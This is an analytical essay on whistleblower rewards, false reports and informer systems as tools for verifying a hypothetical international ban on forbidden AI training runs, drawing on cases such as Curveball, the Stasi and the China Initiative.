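Rewards under the current law, *22 U.S.C. § 2708* (OpenJurist), do not depend on collecting fines. Congress provides the money, and the State Department can pay for information that helps to prevent or frustrate an attack. The usual maximum is $25 million, although the Secretary of State can authorise more. An AI fund could similarly pay when a tip stops a forbidden training run, whether or not anyone pays a penalty.

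The law's definition of terrorism includes substantially helping a state without nuclear weapons acquire a nuclear device. It doesn't mention forbidden AI training, so Congress would probably have to add it. Congress has amended the law many times to cover other problems, including election interference and stolen assets.

However, whistleblowers have no right to a reward, because the Secretary has sole discretion over payment and no court can review the decision. The law also excludes foreign officials who provide information as part of their duties. This exclusion is probably aimed at police officers who are doing their jobs, but a scientist in a state laboratory would have to trust the Secretary to read it that way.

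Payments have averaged far less than the advertised maximum. Sandboxx's *State Department increases its bounty for the leader of al-Qaeda* puts the total paid at more than $250 million to over 125 people, or about $2 million each. A sister programme targeting drug traffickers had paid more than $130 million to 129 people, or about $1 million each, according to the State Department (2023). These averages may include a few very large rewards, but an engineer deciding whether to risk prison should not expect $20 million.

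In November 2026 the programme offered up to $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear programme. It asked about scientists and staff as well as technology (Fox News, *US offers $20 million reward for information on Iran’s nuclear program*, 2026). People can send tips through the encrypted messaging app Signal or through Tor. *US Offers $20M Reward for Info on Iran's Nuclear Program* (Henderson, 2026) notes that international inspectors had lost track of Iran's centrifuges, and that the State Department didn't explain what would earn the full amount.

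This is probably the closest precedent for paying insiders to reveal a secret state project, but an extreme one. The United States had been at war with Iran since February, and President Trump was talking about striking more nuclear sites. An Iranian engineer who revealed a site might therefore be helping to choose a target where her colleagues worked. Iran condemned the offer, and *‘Recruiting accomplices for crime’* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, describes it as a bounty scheme. No public evidence yet shows whether the offer has produced useful tips, and successful ones might stay secret for years.

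### What use is money to someone who can't leave?

A large reward could endanger a whistleblower who stayed in the country. Her bank might report the transfer, and her neighbours might notice her spending. The American law allows rewards in cryptocurrency, which could avoid a bank transfer, but she would still have to convert it into something she could spend without attracting attention.

The programme could instead hold the money abroad until she left, or pay a relative who already lived there. But a reward she may never get to use is worth much less to her. Suppose she has a 10% chance of earning it and, if she does, a 20% chance of leaving to spend it. Her chance of benefiting is then 2%, so the reward would have to rise from $20 million to $100 million. If the verifier could raise her chance of leaving to 80%, $25 million would be enough.

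Getting her out would also reduce what she stood to lose, particularly if her family came too. Beri and Baker suggest offering foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which the United States gives to some witnesses and informants. An official from the American rewards programme for war crimes told VOA that the size of a reward depends partly on what it would cost to keep the informant and their family safe.

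A visa helps an informant only if she can reach the border. Someone who has no passport and expects life in prison is unlikely to report for money, however large the reward. She might still report out of conscience if she had a safe way to send the message and believed someone would act on it.

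## What would false and mistaken reports do to an agreement?

A verifier that makes reporting safe and well paid will also receive more false reports. Some will come from people who misunderstood what they saw, and others from people who invented a story to get money, asylum or revenge on a former boss. A government could also send thousands of false reports, either to hide a true one among them or to make people stop trusting the system.

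No single remedy prevents every kind of false or mistaken report. The threat of a fine might stop someone from lying for a reward, but it won't prevent an honest mistake or deter an intelligence service from planting a false report.

### Honest mistakes

Under the MIRI draft, a company could use the same chips legally or illegally. It may run an existing chatbot on a thousand chips, but may not use them to train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A technician who replaces broken parts would see the same racks in both cases. A network engineer has a better chance of telling the difference because training with today's methods needs much faster connections between chips, as Scher and colleagues point out.

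Even someone who knows that the chips are training a model can miscalculate how much computation the run uses. Suppose a thousand H100s train a model for 13 days at half their top speed. With 8-bit arithmetic, the run uses about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the limit. With 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast, it uses about 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP and is legal if inspectors approved it. An engineer who knew the number of chips and days but wrongly assumed 8-bit arithmetic would report a legal run in good faith. She also might not know that inspectors had approved the run, if her managers had no reason to show her the paperwork.

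Research is even harder to judge. The draft bans work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but allows research on specific applications such as drug discovery. But a cheaper way to train a model of proteins might also work for chatbots. The technical body can also change which research it prohibits, so someone relying on last year's rules might report work that has become legal. Scher and colleagues suggest placing auditors inside projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research, so they evidently expect outsiders to have trouble making the distinction.

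Secrecy is weak evidence of a violation. Armies and intelligence agencies have large computer centres that have nothing to do with AI. A guard at one of them would see armed patrols, locked doors and lorries full of servers, and might see the same things at a secret AI project.

The verifier could prevent some of these mistakes by talking to people before they make a formal report. Beri and Baker recommend that a whistleblower office advise people who aren't sure whether they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. A question about the arithmetic might keep the engineer from sending a mistaken report, or show her what else she needs to find out.

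### Why most tips that pass screening could still be false

Suppose the verifier receives 1,000 tips about one country in a year, and only 2 are true. A total of 1,000 isn't extreme, since the SEC gets about 25,000 tips a year. Suppose also that the verifier's staff screen the tips well, passing 90% of the true ones and only 2% of the false ones.

- True tips that pass: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- False tips that pass: 998 × 0.02 = about 20

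About 22 tips pass the staff's screening, and on average fewer than 2 of them (about 8%) are true. The staff rejected 98% of the false tips, but there were so many more false tips than true ones to begin with that most of the remaining tips are still false. If each tip names a different site, the verifier can't inspect them all, because the MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

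This can change a lot with a second source, such as another insider, a satellite photograph or a record of chip sales. The table shows what happens if the verifier keeps only the tips that a second source supports.

| Second source | True tips left | False tips left | Chance that a remaining tip is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| Independent, and supports 90% of true tips and 2% of false ones | 1.6 | 0.4 | 80% |
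| Independent but hard to find: supports 30% of true tips and 2% of false ones | 0.5 | 0.4 | 57% |
| Not independent: supports 90% of true tips and 50% of false ones | 1.6 | 10 | 14% |

A second report helps mainly when it is independent of the first. Two technicians who heard the same rumour in the canteen provide little more evidence than one. The third row is also worrying, because the verifier would miss most real violations while waiting for confirmation. A hidden project may have very few insiders who are willing to talk, so the second source will often have to be physical evidence.

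Whether an 8% chance justifies an inspection depends on how much the verifier gains by finding a violation. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), which models genuine and malicious reports in Britain's National Health Service, assumes that investigating every report isn't worthwhile. In the model, the chance that a report is genuine, multiplied by the benefit of investigating a genuine one, is less than the cost of an investigation.

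In the AI example, inspecting every unscreened tip would make sense only if finding a violation were worth at least 500 times the cost of an inspection. Screening would lower that threshold to about 12 times the cost, and a good second source would lower it to 1.25 times. Stopping a project that might build superintelligence is surely worth more than the cost of a dozen inspections, so the cap of 20 would be a bigger problem than the cost, at least when many tips concern the same country.

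### Curveball

In early 2000, American intelligence began receiving reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer whom German intelligence was questioning. He said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories, and that he had helped to develop them. By September 2001, the Americans had circulated almost 100 of his reports under the code name Curveball. In October 2002, mostly because of them, an official US estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons.

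Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, made the same accusation at the UN Security Council in February 2003. Both major official US investigations found that this part of the speech relied mainly on Curveball, according to the National Security Archive. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the following month. They found no mobile weapons laboratories, and Iraq had probably destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Curveball supplied one of the American government's most alarming arguments for the war, but he didn't cause it by himself, since the government also made claims about nuclear and chemical weapons.

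In 2004 President Bush appointed a commission, chaired by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, to find out what had gone wrong. It concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons, the Arms Control Association reports. It also found that officials had missed or dismissed many warnings about Curveball:

- In May 2000, an American official met him and noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English. The German service had said that he spoke none.
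- By early 2001, the Germans were describing him as "out of control" and couldn't find him.
- In 2001, satellite photographs showed a wall across the path that his mobile laboratories supposedly used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.
- In April 2002, another foreign intelligence service warned that some of his behaviour was typical of people who invent things, although it was inclined to believe much of his story.
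- In autumn 2002, a German representative told a senior CIA officer over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. This is the officer's own account.

These doubts never reached Powell. The military intelligence service that circulated the reports thought checking the source was the analysts' job. The analysts believed Curveball because his reports were detailed and technically plausible, and because they already expected Iraq to be cheating. When searches found no mobile laboratories, the analysts concluded that Iraq had hidden them well.

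Curveball also seemed to have support from three other people, who had each provided one report about mobile laboratories. American officials judged one of them a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts started using it again two months later. Another took back his story after the invasion. A second source is therefore useful only if somebody has checked it too.

The CIA didn't get to question Curveball properly until March 2004, a year after the invasion. By then, investigators had learned that his employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. He also claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 people in 1998, but he had been abroad that year.

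The CIA suspected that he had lied to get permanent asylum, and one official noticed that he had become less helpful once he no longer needed help with resettlement. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had invented the story to bring down Saddam Hussein and was proud of it, according to RFE/RL. Both explanations could be true. Either way, a programme that offered no cash could still have attracted him. The MIRI draft offers whistleblowers asylum, which is probably essential for honest people in danger but gives others a reason to lie.

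### When "credible evidence" permits an attack

The 2002 estimate described one defector, Curveball, as "credible". The word apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought that he was reliable. The MIRI draft uses the same word to set its standards of evidence. A challenge inspection requires "credible information", and Article XII, which permits sabotage and military strikes, requires only "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The article doesn't specify how many sources this takes, or require the attacking state to convince anyone else beforehand.

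As safeguards, the article makes force a last resort, requires any attack to be necessary and proportionate, and requires the attacking state to publish a statement that identifies its targets and explains what would make it stop. But a state can skip sanctions and other milder steps in an emergency, and a training run that might finish in a few weeks could easily look like an emergency.

The Executive Council's later review is a weak check, because the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets the article's requirements. That promise could prevent a wider war when the evidence is good, but a country that had just lost a data centre because of a lie might not keep it.

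The draft makes it easier to attack a site than to inspect it. Both Washington and Beijing must approve an inspection, but either could order a strike alone. Inspecting should be easier, because a mistaken inspection wastes a few days and embarrasses people, while a mistaken strike could kill people. Even if a second source raised the chance that a tip was true to 80%, one in five attacks based on such tips would hit an innocent site.

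Scher and colleagues set deadlines of hours or days for resolving disputes, hoping that states would wait for a ruling before using force. The agreement could go further and require a state to request an inspection before using force, unless it had strong physical evidence of an immediate danger. The accused government would then have a chance to disprove a false report by letting inspectors in.

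### Flooding the verifier on purpose

Portnoy warned in 1971 that a flood of false reports could make an international authority less alert and slower to react. He also thought repeated false alarms would cause so many crises that an agreement might not last long. Rotblat added that a government planning a violation might want false reports, because a discredited reporting system couldn't expose it. He compared the problem to hoax calls about bombs on aircraft.

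Suppose a government adds 5,000 false tips to the 1,000 in the earlier example. If the screening works as well as before, about 120 false tips survive along with the 1.8 true ones, so a surviving tip has about a 1.5% chance of being true. Confirmation from the good independent source would raise that to 40%, but the staff would have to look for it for 122 tips instead of 22.

A violator could also use up the annual cap on inspections by sending false tips about itself. Early in the year, it could send convincing tips about 20 of its own innocent warehouses. If the verifier inspected all of them, it would have no inspections left when a true tip arrived in June. The Council could raise the cap, but the United States or China could refuse. The verifier should therefore keep some inspections in reserve, and the agreement could exempt an inspection from the cap if the inspected government turned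 out to have sent the tip.

A rival government that wants to know what is inside a foreign military base has a different reason to lie, because a false tip about hidden chips might get inspectors inside. The draft limits inspectors to passing on information relevant to the agreement, which makes such a lie less rewarding but doesn't remove the temptation.

Crude floods of tips are fairly easy to deal with, like the thousands the SEC received from just two people. AI could make a flood much harder to spot, because one person with a language model could produce thousands of tips, each with a different writing style, job title and set of technical details. Detail helped convince the analysts who believed Curveball, and it now takes almost no effort to produce. If better writing raised the share of false tips that passed screening from 2% to 10%, about 100 of the original 998 would pass instead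 of 20.

Documents would be less useful as proof too. In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency examined papers about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger and immediately saw that they were forgeries. They contained misspelled words and forged signatures, and one referred to a Wednesday that was really a Friday. The CIA had had access to the papers for months but hadn't checked whether they were genuine. A good language model would probably help a forger avoid mistakes like the wrong weekday, which would make forgeries harder to detect.

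The verifier would therefore have to judge a tip less by how it reads and more by whether it contains something a stranger couldn't know. An insider might give the serial numbers of several chips, which the verifier could compare with the manufacturer's records. She might also predict that the cooling system will shut down for maintenance on Thursday night, which a heat-measuring satellite could confirm. A government staging a hoax could pass these tests, but it would have to provide real chips or shut down a real building, which is much more expensive than writing 5,000 messages.

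Rejecting every tip that an AI helped to write would be a mistake. An honest engineer might use a language model to translate her report or to keep her employer from recognising her writing style. The verifier could also use AI to compare thousands of tips and find those that repeat the same invented details.

### Paying late and punishing lies

Paying only after inspectors confirm a violation removes the easiest way to make money from a false report, but someone could still plant evidence. If a liar had a 1% chance of fooling inspectors and collecting $20 million, they would gain $200,000 on average. If the verifier also had a 50% chance of catching and punishing the liar, the fine would have to exceed $400,000 for lying to lose money on average.

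Larger rewards therefore need larger penalties for lying, as *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* recommends. In the same paper, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo note that false reports haven't been a major problem in several American programmes, despite frequent warnings. But they add that reward programmes aren't viable if courts often make mistakes, whistleblowers have weak protection, or penalties for false reports are mild. An AI agreement might have one or more of these weaknesses.

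A new verifier would have no experienced courts, and much of its evidence would be secret. The accused government would also have a strong incentive to call a true report a lie. If it could prosecute people for false reporting, it could legally punish honest whistleblowers. An independent panel should therefore decide whether someone lied, and it should punish only deliberate lies. Otherwise, the engineer who guessed the wrong kind of arithmetic could go to prison, and her colleagues would learn not to report what they see.

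### Should the verifier accept anonymous tips?

Rotblat's rule of ignoring anonymous tips would make crude attempts to flood the authority with false tips harder, because each tip would need a person willing to give their name. He also wanted the authority to investigate that person's good faith before acting on the tip. More recent proposals, including the MIRI draft, mostly allow anonymous tips, and Beri and Baker would take them through a lawyer or an online platform.

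The Curveball case is weak support for Rotblat's rule. German intelligence knew who Curveball was and questioned him repeatedly, but the Americans who relied on him didn't do enough to check his story. A name is useful because it lets the verifier check where and when somebody worked, but this may be impossible if the employer is a secret laboratory in a closed country.

A better rule would be to demand more evidence for more serious responses. An anonymous tip could be enough to point a satellite at a warehouse or to ask a chip maker about a shipment. An inspection could require at least one detail that the verifier has checked for itself. A state should use force on the basis of a tip only if somebody independent has questioned the source and there is also physical evidence.

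### Sifting reports in stages

Portnoy cites the European Commission on Human Rights as a working example of an international body that handled many complaints from individuals. It had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953. The Commission rejected about 95% of them without asking the accused government for comments, and about 150 more after hearing from the government. It combined many of the rest because they raised the same issue, and sent only about 18 cases on to a court or a committee of ministers.

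His procedure for arms control would have similar stages. A rival power would first compare each report with its own intelligence and drop any that seemed baseless. The authority would then put the remaining reports to the accused government, which could explain itself, provide documents and, if necessary, allow an inspection. Sanctions would follow only if the government couldn't show that it had complied or wouldn't correct the violation.

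If 1,000 AI tips went through at the same rates as the human rights applications, about 44 would remain after the first stage and about 12 after the second, which is within the cap of 20 inspections. But the Commission mostly applied legal rules about which complaints it could hear, so its rejection rate isn't evidence that it could tell true reports from false ones. Its applicants also usually knew what had happened to them, while an AI worker may have to guess what a computer was doing.

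The procedure has other problems. A rival might pass on a weak report to get an excuse to attack, or drop a good one to keep the information to itself. Confronting the accused government could also give it time to move the chips and look for the source. Portnoy's stages would work better if the verifier's own analysts did the first check alongside the rival, and if the verifier asked for access and an explanation at the same time.

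### Why the verifier shouldn't react too predictably

Suppose a verifier inspects a laboratory whenever someone there reports a violation, and never otherwise. When only one engineer knows about a violation, the director can threaten to punish her if inspectors come. An inspection would prove that she had reported it, so she stays silent.

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model an authority, a possible violator and a person who might report him. The violator can credibly threaten to retaliate if the authority intervenes. They find that an authority that responds too closely to reports will stop receiving them. It has to weaken the link between reports and interventions, so that an intervention doesn't reveal whether anyone reported.

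Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that the engineer reports. The verifier inspects after half of her reports, and also in 5% of the months when she says nothing. Only about 17% of inspections would then result from a report. If the director punished her after every inspection, he would be mistaken five times in six, on average. His threat would also deter her less, because staying silent would no longer guarantee her safety.

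Ignoring half of the true reports would be dangerous when a training run might take only a few weeks. An AI verifier could instead follow up every serious report and rely on random inspections to protect the source. With the same numbers, the chance that an inspection came from a report would be about 29%. But if each of just 30 sites had a 5% chance of a random inspection each month, the verifier would make about 18 random inspections a year. That is nearly the whole allowance under the MIRI draft, so random inspections would need a separate allowance.

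Fear also affects how much the verifier can learn from several witnesses. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) finds that the risk of retaliation makes reports more informative when witnesses tend to have seen the same thing, and less informative when one witness's evidence makes another's less likely. So two frightened engineers who worked on the same training run might be a better pair of sources than two people from separate parts of a project, as long as they didn't just repeat each other's story.

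The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of violations, because people decide whether to report partly based on what the verifier does. If tips stopped after the verifier started inspecting every site that an insider named, violations might have become rarer, or insiders might have become more afraid to report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that an authority can still learn something by comparing reports under different policies. A verifier could follow up on reports more often in some places than in others and see where people stop reporting.

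## Does paying people to inform damage trust and civil liberties?

A false report can ruin the person it names, and a system that invites reports can make colleagues wary of each other even when most reports are true. Some of the worst informant systems in history didn't rely on cash, so banning rewards wouldn't be enough to prevent the harm. The harm seems to depend more on what counts as an offence and how much evidence the authorities need before they punish someone.

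### Reporting a building or a person

An engineer who reports a thousand unregistered chips in a warehouse is mainly accusing an organisation. Inspectors can count the chips and take them away without first deciding which employee is guilty.

Denunciation means reporting someone to an authority that can punish them, whether or not the report is true or well meant. Suppose a doctoral student tells the verifier that her office mate is testing a forbidden training method at home. She might be sincere, or she might be competing with him for a job. He might be using eight chips, which would be legal to own under the MIRI draft. The police would have to search his flat, read his notes and decide what his experiments were for. If they decided wrongly, he could go to prison for legal research.

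A ban on AI research would invite both kinds of report. Scher expects that penalties could include prison, and wants the rules to cover "rogue academics" as well as companies and governments. He warns that badly designed verification could be used for political repression, but he thinks whistleblowers pose "little risk of co-option". That seems right for reports about hidden data centres but too optimistic for reports about individuals, because a government could use a colleague's accusation as an excuse to arrest a computer scientist who had criticised it.

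### What changes when informers have something to gain

In *Denunciation and Social Control* (2017), the sociologist Bergemann used records from two very different places to compare people who expected to benefit from denouncing others with people who didn't.

The first was the area around Soria, in northern Spain, where the Inquisition was looking for converts from Judaism who secretly kept their old religion. Until 1500, the inquisitors usually gave converts 30 days to confess and tell everything they knew about others, and promised them light penalties in return. From 1500 the inquisitors still asked for denunciations but stopped offering protection. Bergemann analysed 468 denunciations from before and after the change.

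The second was Russia between 1613 and 1649, where people were supposed to report any word or deed against the tsar. Free people got no reward for reporting and in practice had little to fear if they kept quiet. Prisoners widely believed a report could get them released. These records contain 411 denunciations.

| | Spain, with protection | Spain, without protection | Russian prisoners | Free Russians |
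|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denounced more than one person | 23% | 13% | 18% | 3% |
| Denounced someone they knew well | 27% | 51% | No data | No data |
| Denounced someone already dead | 25% | 5% | No data | No data |
| Officials judged the report false | No data | No data | 74% | 28% |

People with something to gain tried to please the authorities. They named more people, and in Spain they more often reported the Jewish practices that the inquisitors most wanted to hear about. Naming the dead was a fairly harmless way to look helpful. People with nothing to gain were more likely to accuse someone close to them, which fits Bergemann's view that they were using the authorities to hurt rivals. Among the Russians who admitted lying, 18% of those who were free gave spite as the reason, compared with 2% of the prisoners.

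The gap between 74% and 28% doesn't show how many people would lie for a cash reward. The prisoners wanted freedom, had little to lose, and may have been more willing to lie to begin with, as Bergemann acknowledges. Officials also sometimes used torture, so they can't have been very good at telling which reports were true. Still, officials thought more than a quarter of the reports from free people were false, even though nobody was paying for them. So an AI agreement would attract malicious reports even without rewards.

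The Spanish Inquisition's promise of protection is an uncomfortable precedent for offering leniency to people who confess their part in a secret AI project. In Valencia, the inquisitors tried 88% of those who had come forward, often on the grounds that they had held something back. A modern offer of leniency should be legally binding and should depend on information that inspectors can check, such as the location of a cluster, rather than on how many colleagues the person names.

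### England's common informers

England paid informers cash for centuries. Many laws let any member of the public sue a person who had broken them and keep part of the fine, often half. People who did this were called common informers, and some made a living from it. The arrangement was useful to a government with few police, but it also allowed blackmail, since an informer could threaten to sue a shopkeeper and then accept a bribe to drop the case. Parliament tried to stop this in 1576 by forbidding informers to settle without a court's permission.

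Informers were also widely hated. After the Gin Act of 1736 offered £5 for reporting unlicensed gin sellers, London crowds attacked informers and killed some of them. By the twentieth century, the remaining cases often involved obsolete rules. In 1931 a solicitor's clerk, Millie Orpen, won £5,000 from a cinema company that had opened on Sundays, in breach of a law from 1780. Parliament abolished the system in 1951.

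The harm was real but much smaller than the Inquisition's, because the informer usually had to sue openly over a breach of a written law and convince a court. The remaining harm was mostly harassment and extortion. An AI agreement could reduce both by refusing to pay for trivial breaches, such as a form filed a week late, and by making it an offence to sell one's silence. If whistleblowers could take a neglected case to an independent tribunal, they shouldn't be able to settle it privately.

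The method returned in Texas in 2021, with a law that lets almost anyone sue a person who helps someone get an illegal abortion, and collect at least $10,000. In The Wire's interview *See Something, Say Something*, Bergemann argues that such laws help authorities uncover things the police can't easily see. They also make people afraid of their neighbours, because nobody knows who might turn them in.

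### What the Stasi did to trust

The best measurements of that fear's lasting effects come from East Germany. In the 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, had about 142,000 unofficial informers, or 0.84% of the population. These informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

It's hard to isolate the effect of the informers, because the Stasi may have recruited more of them in places that were already distrustful or poor. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reduces this problem by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The central government decided nearly everything in East Germany, but each Stasi district office chose its own surveillance strategy, so counties that were otherwise similar could have quite different numbers of informers. The paper uses surveys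 that followed East Germans for up to 20 years after 1990.

They estimated the effect of about 14 extra informers per 10,000 people, an increase of more than a third over the average county:

- Trust in strangers fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which is a fairly small change.
- The share of people who intended to vote fell by 4.5 percentage points.
- People with jobs earned €84 a month less, roughly the effect of 0.6 fewer years at school.
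- People spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed.

The number of informers didn't predict differences between the paired counties in the 1920s and 1930s, which suggests that it didn't simply reflect older divisions. But the estimates can't separate the effects of informers from those of everything else the Stasi did, such as arresting people and keeping critics out of university. In ZEW's *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages*, Sebastian Siegloch, one of the researchers, said that the effects were fading from one generation to the next and that the Stasi alone couldn't explain why eastern Germany was poorer than the west.

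The study is better evidence about informants than about whistleblowers. Stasi officers picked their informers and generally turned volunteers away, whereas a whistleblower programme relies on people coming forward. An intelligence service that recruited people inside AI laboratories would be working much more like the Stasi. Three informants in a laboratory of 287 people would be about 1% of the staff, roughly the density of active informers in the most heavily infiltrated East German county.

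The comparison with the Stasi exaggerates the likely harm if informants report only on chips and training runs, since the Stasi also wanted to know about people's opinions and private lives. But other staff wouldn't know what the informants were reporting. Staff would have less reason to suspect each other if the verifier publicly promised not to recruit people to watch their colleagues. The promise wouldn't bind rival intelligence services, which would probably recruit informants with or without an agreement.

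### Who would be accused?

Bergemann's results suggest that people who want a reward will accuse whoever the authorities already suspect. In the United States, that could easily be a researcher from China. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned theirs in the United States.

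The Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in November 2018 to stop the theft of American technology for China's benefit, shows who came under suspicion when officials went looking for a rival's helpers. It wasn't a reward programme, so it isn't evidence about the effect of paying for tips. In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases against 148 people, 88% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the main law against economic espionage. Many others were about researchers who hadn't disclosed their links with China when applying for grants.

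About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. Some of the rest were abroad or awaiting trial, so the lack of a conviction didn't mean they were innocent. The threat was also real. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. But several prosecutions of academics collapsed. At the trial of Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, an FBI agent admitted that he had used false information to put Hu on a no-fly list and had tried to recruit him as an informant. A judge acquitted Hu in September 2021.

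In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their China Initiative case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. The Justice Department ended the initiative a month later, saying it had created a harmful perception of bias.

Scientists could lose their careers without a trial. The National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, ran its own inquiries into scientists' foreign links. *Science* magazine reported in 2023 that 246 scientists had come under suspicion. Of these, 81% identified as Asian, and 103 had lost their jobs.

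The effects also reached people whom nobody had accused. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower, but hundreds of respondents were afraid to conduct research.

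Researchers in China with American friends or co-authors could face the same problem. China's national security rewards start at 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), and people can report anonymously, according to Radio Free Asia's *China sets up hotline with financial rewards for 'national security' tip-offs*. The rules ask for clear targets or leads that officials can verify, according to Ma's *China offers rewards of over US$15,000 for national security tip-offs*. This is sensible, but "national security" is a very broad category. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that when the Ministry of State Security launched a reporting website in 2018, its examples of suspicious conduct included foreigners meeting anyone "strongly suspected" of endangering state security.

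Few people seem to have earned these rewards. The ministry says it has honoured more than 800 people since 2019, according to *More than 800 people honored for reporting activities endangering national security* (2026) in Global Times, a state newspaper. That is about 100 a year in a country of 1.4 billion. Those honoured include fishermen who pulled surveillance devices out of the sea and a student who reported somebody selling state secrets. The total doesn't show how many people sent reports, or what happened to anyone they wrongly accused.

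Governments can also start seeking reports on new subjects. In the first half of 2026, more than a dozen Chinese cities encouraged or rewarded reports of "illegal" religious activity, according to Human Rights Watch's *China Wants Citizens to Report Illegal Religious Practice* (2026). A country that built a reporting system for AI research could later use it against churches or political opponents.

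Suspicion would harm the agreement as well as the people suspected. A Chinese engineer in California who speaks Chinese and English and knows people at laboratories in both countries could be an excellent source. She is less likely to contact the verifier if she thinks the FBI will investigate her for it.

Group loyalty may also affect who gets reported. Bergemann and a colleague used a 2010 survey of American federal employees, nearly 3,000 of whom knew about wrongdoing by a coworker. He told The Wire that people in close-knit teams were less likely to report a member of their own team but more likely to report someone outside it. When someone in a laboratory reports a person outside their team, the tip may therefore partly reflect team loyalty.

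### Stings and entrapment

Scher's list of 28 measures includes sting operations. Investigators would pose as a secret project to see which researchers were willing to join, or as customers to see which chip owners would rent to them. Police already use stings against drug dealers and people trying to buy materials for weapons of mass destruction.

Stings could be useful even if they caught hardly anyone, because a researcher who received a mysterious job offer would have to wonder whether it came from the police. That would make it harder for real secret projects to recruit.

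The danger is entrapment, which means persuading someone to commit a crime they wouldn't otherwise have committed. Suppose that, among 1,000 researchers who lost their jobs because of an AI agreement, 10 would go looking for an illegal project and another 90 would join one only if somebody offered them $5 million. A sting that offered everyone $5 million could lead to 100 convictions, 90 of them of people who might otherwise never have broken the law. Prosecutors could reply that a real project might have made the same offer, which is a good argument if such offers are common, but not if only the police make them.

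Paying undercover informants makes this worse. In 2009 Shahed Hussain, a paid FBI informant, offered $250,000 to James Cromitie, a poor man in Newburgh, New York, to join a fake plot to bomb synagogues. Cromitie and three other men received 25-year sentences, and the courts rejected their claims of entrapment. In 2023 the judge ordered the early release of the three other men and wrote that the real lead conspirator was the United States.

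Several rules would reduce the risk. They could require investigators to have a judge's approval and some earlier evidence against the particular person, to state clearly that the project is illegal, and to offer no more than a real project would plausibly pay. The informant's own pay shouldn't depend on a conviction.

Stings could also frighten whistleblowers. A government with a secret project could send its staff messages that seemed to come from the verifier and arrest anyone who replied. If the verifier ran stings too, an engineer would have even more reason to suspect that an offer of help was a trap. The office that receives tips should therefore never take part in stings.

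### Rotblat's loyalty to mankind

Strong dislike of informers can protect wrongdoers. Rotblat noted that children don't tell on their siblings, and that pupils and trade unionists shun those who report on the group. Groups need loyalty to survive, but bullies exploit it because they know their victims will keep quiet.

Rotblat argued that people gradually add loyalties to larger groups, which can offer them more security. Loyalty to the nation already overrides loyalty to a school or profession. Since nuclear weapons threatened everyone, he wanted people to develop a loyalty to mankind that would extend their patriotism rather than replace it. He thought scientists were already close to this because science is international. He expected the stigma of disloyalty to disappear if national and international law approved of reporting.

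I find this argument persuasive for a hidden project that might build superintelligence. If the project could kill everyone, the engineer who exposes it is also protecting her colleagues and her country, so loyalty to them would be a poor reason to keep quiet. The argument is much weaker for a student with eight chips, who is unlikely to endanger anybody soon and could lose years of his life to a mistaken accusation.

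People who accept a loyalty to mankind can still disagree about what it requires. An engineer might sincerely believe that her country has to build superintelligence first to prevent a worse government from doing so. Rotblat included the Rosenbergs, an American couple executed in 1953 for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, among those whom governments had punished for putting humanitarian needs above national law. Many people would say the couple was helping a rival. The MIRI draft would make it harder to distinguish serving mankind from helping a rival, because its technical body shares everything it receives with Washington and Beijing.

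Modern reward programmes give some grounds for optimism. The SEC received fewer than one tip for every 10,000 American workers in fiscal 2025, excluding those from two people who sent thousands each. After 15 years of large rewards, nothing like mass denunciation has happened. But tip counts can't measure whether rewards have harmed trust between colleagues.

People can also denounce each other in large numbers without a reward. Bergemann cites more than 17,000 denunciations in Nazi Germany in 1937 for violations of a single law, and he attributes most denunciation there to personal motives. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials encouraged New Yorkers to report people who weren't wearing masks or keeping their distance, and thousands reported their neighbours within a couple of months, though the consequences were far milder than in Nazi Germany.

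### What makes informing dangerous

The table compares some of these systems. The row for the MIRI draft is partly a guess, because each country's courts would decide how to punish its own citizens.

| System | What was the offence? | Could the accused know their accuser? | What came before punishment? | Was there a duty to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish Inquisition | Heresy, including curses | No | An unfair trial, after jail and loss of property | Strong pressure |
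| Stasi | Political dissent, broadly understood | Usually not | Often no trial | Officers recruited informers |
| Common informers | Breaking a particular law | Yes | A court case | No |
| SEC rewards | Breaking securities law | Often not | A legal case or a settlement | No |
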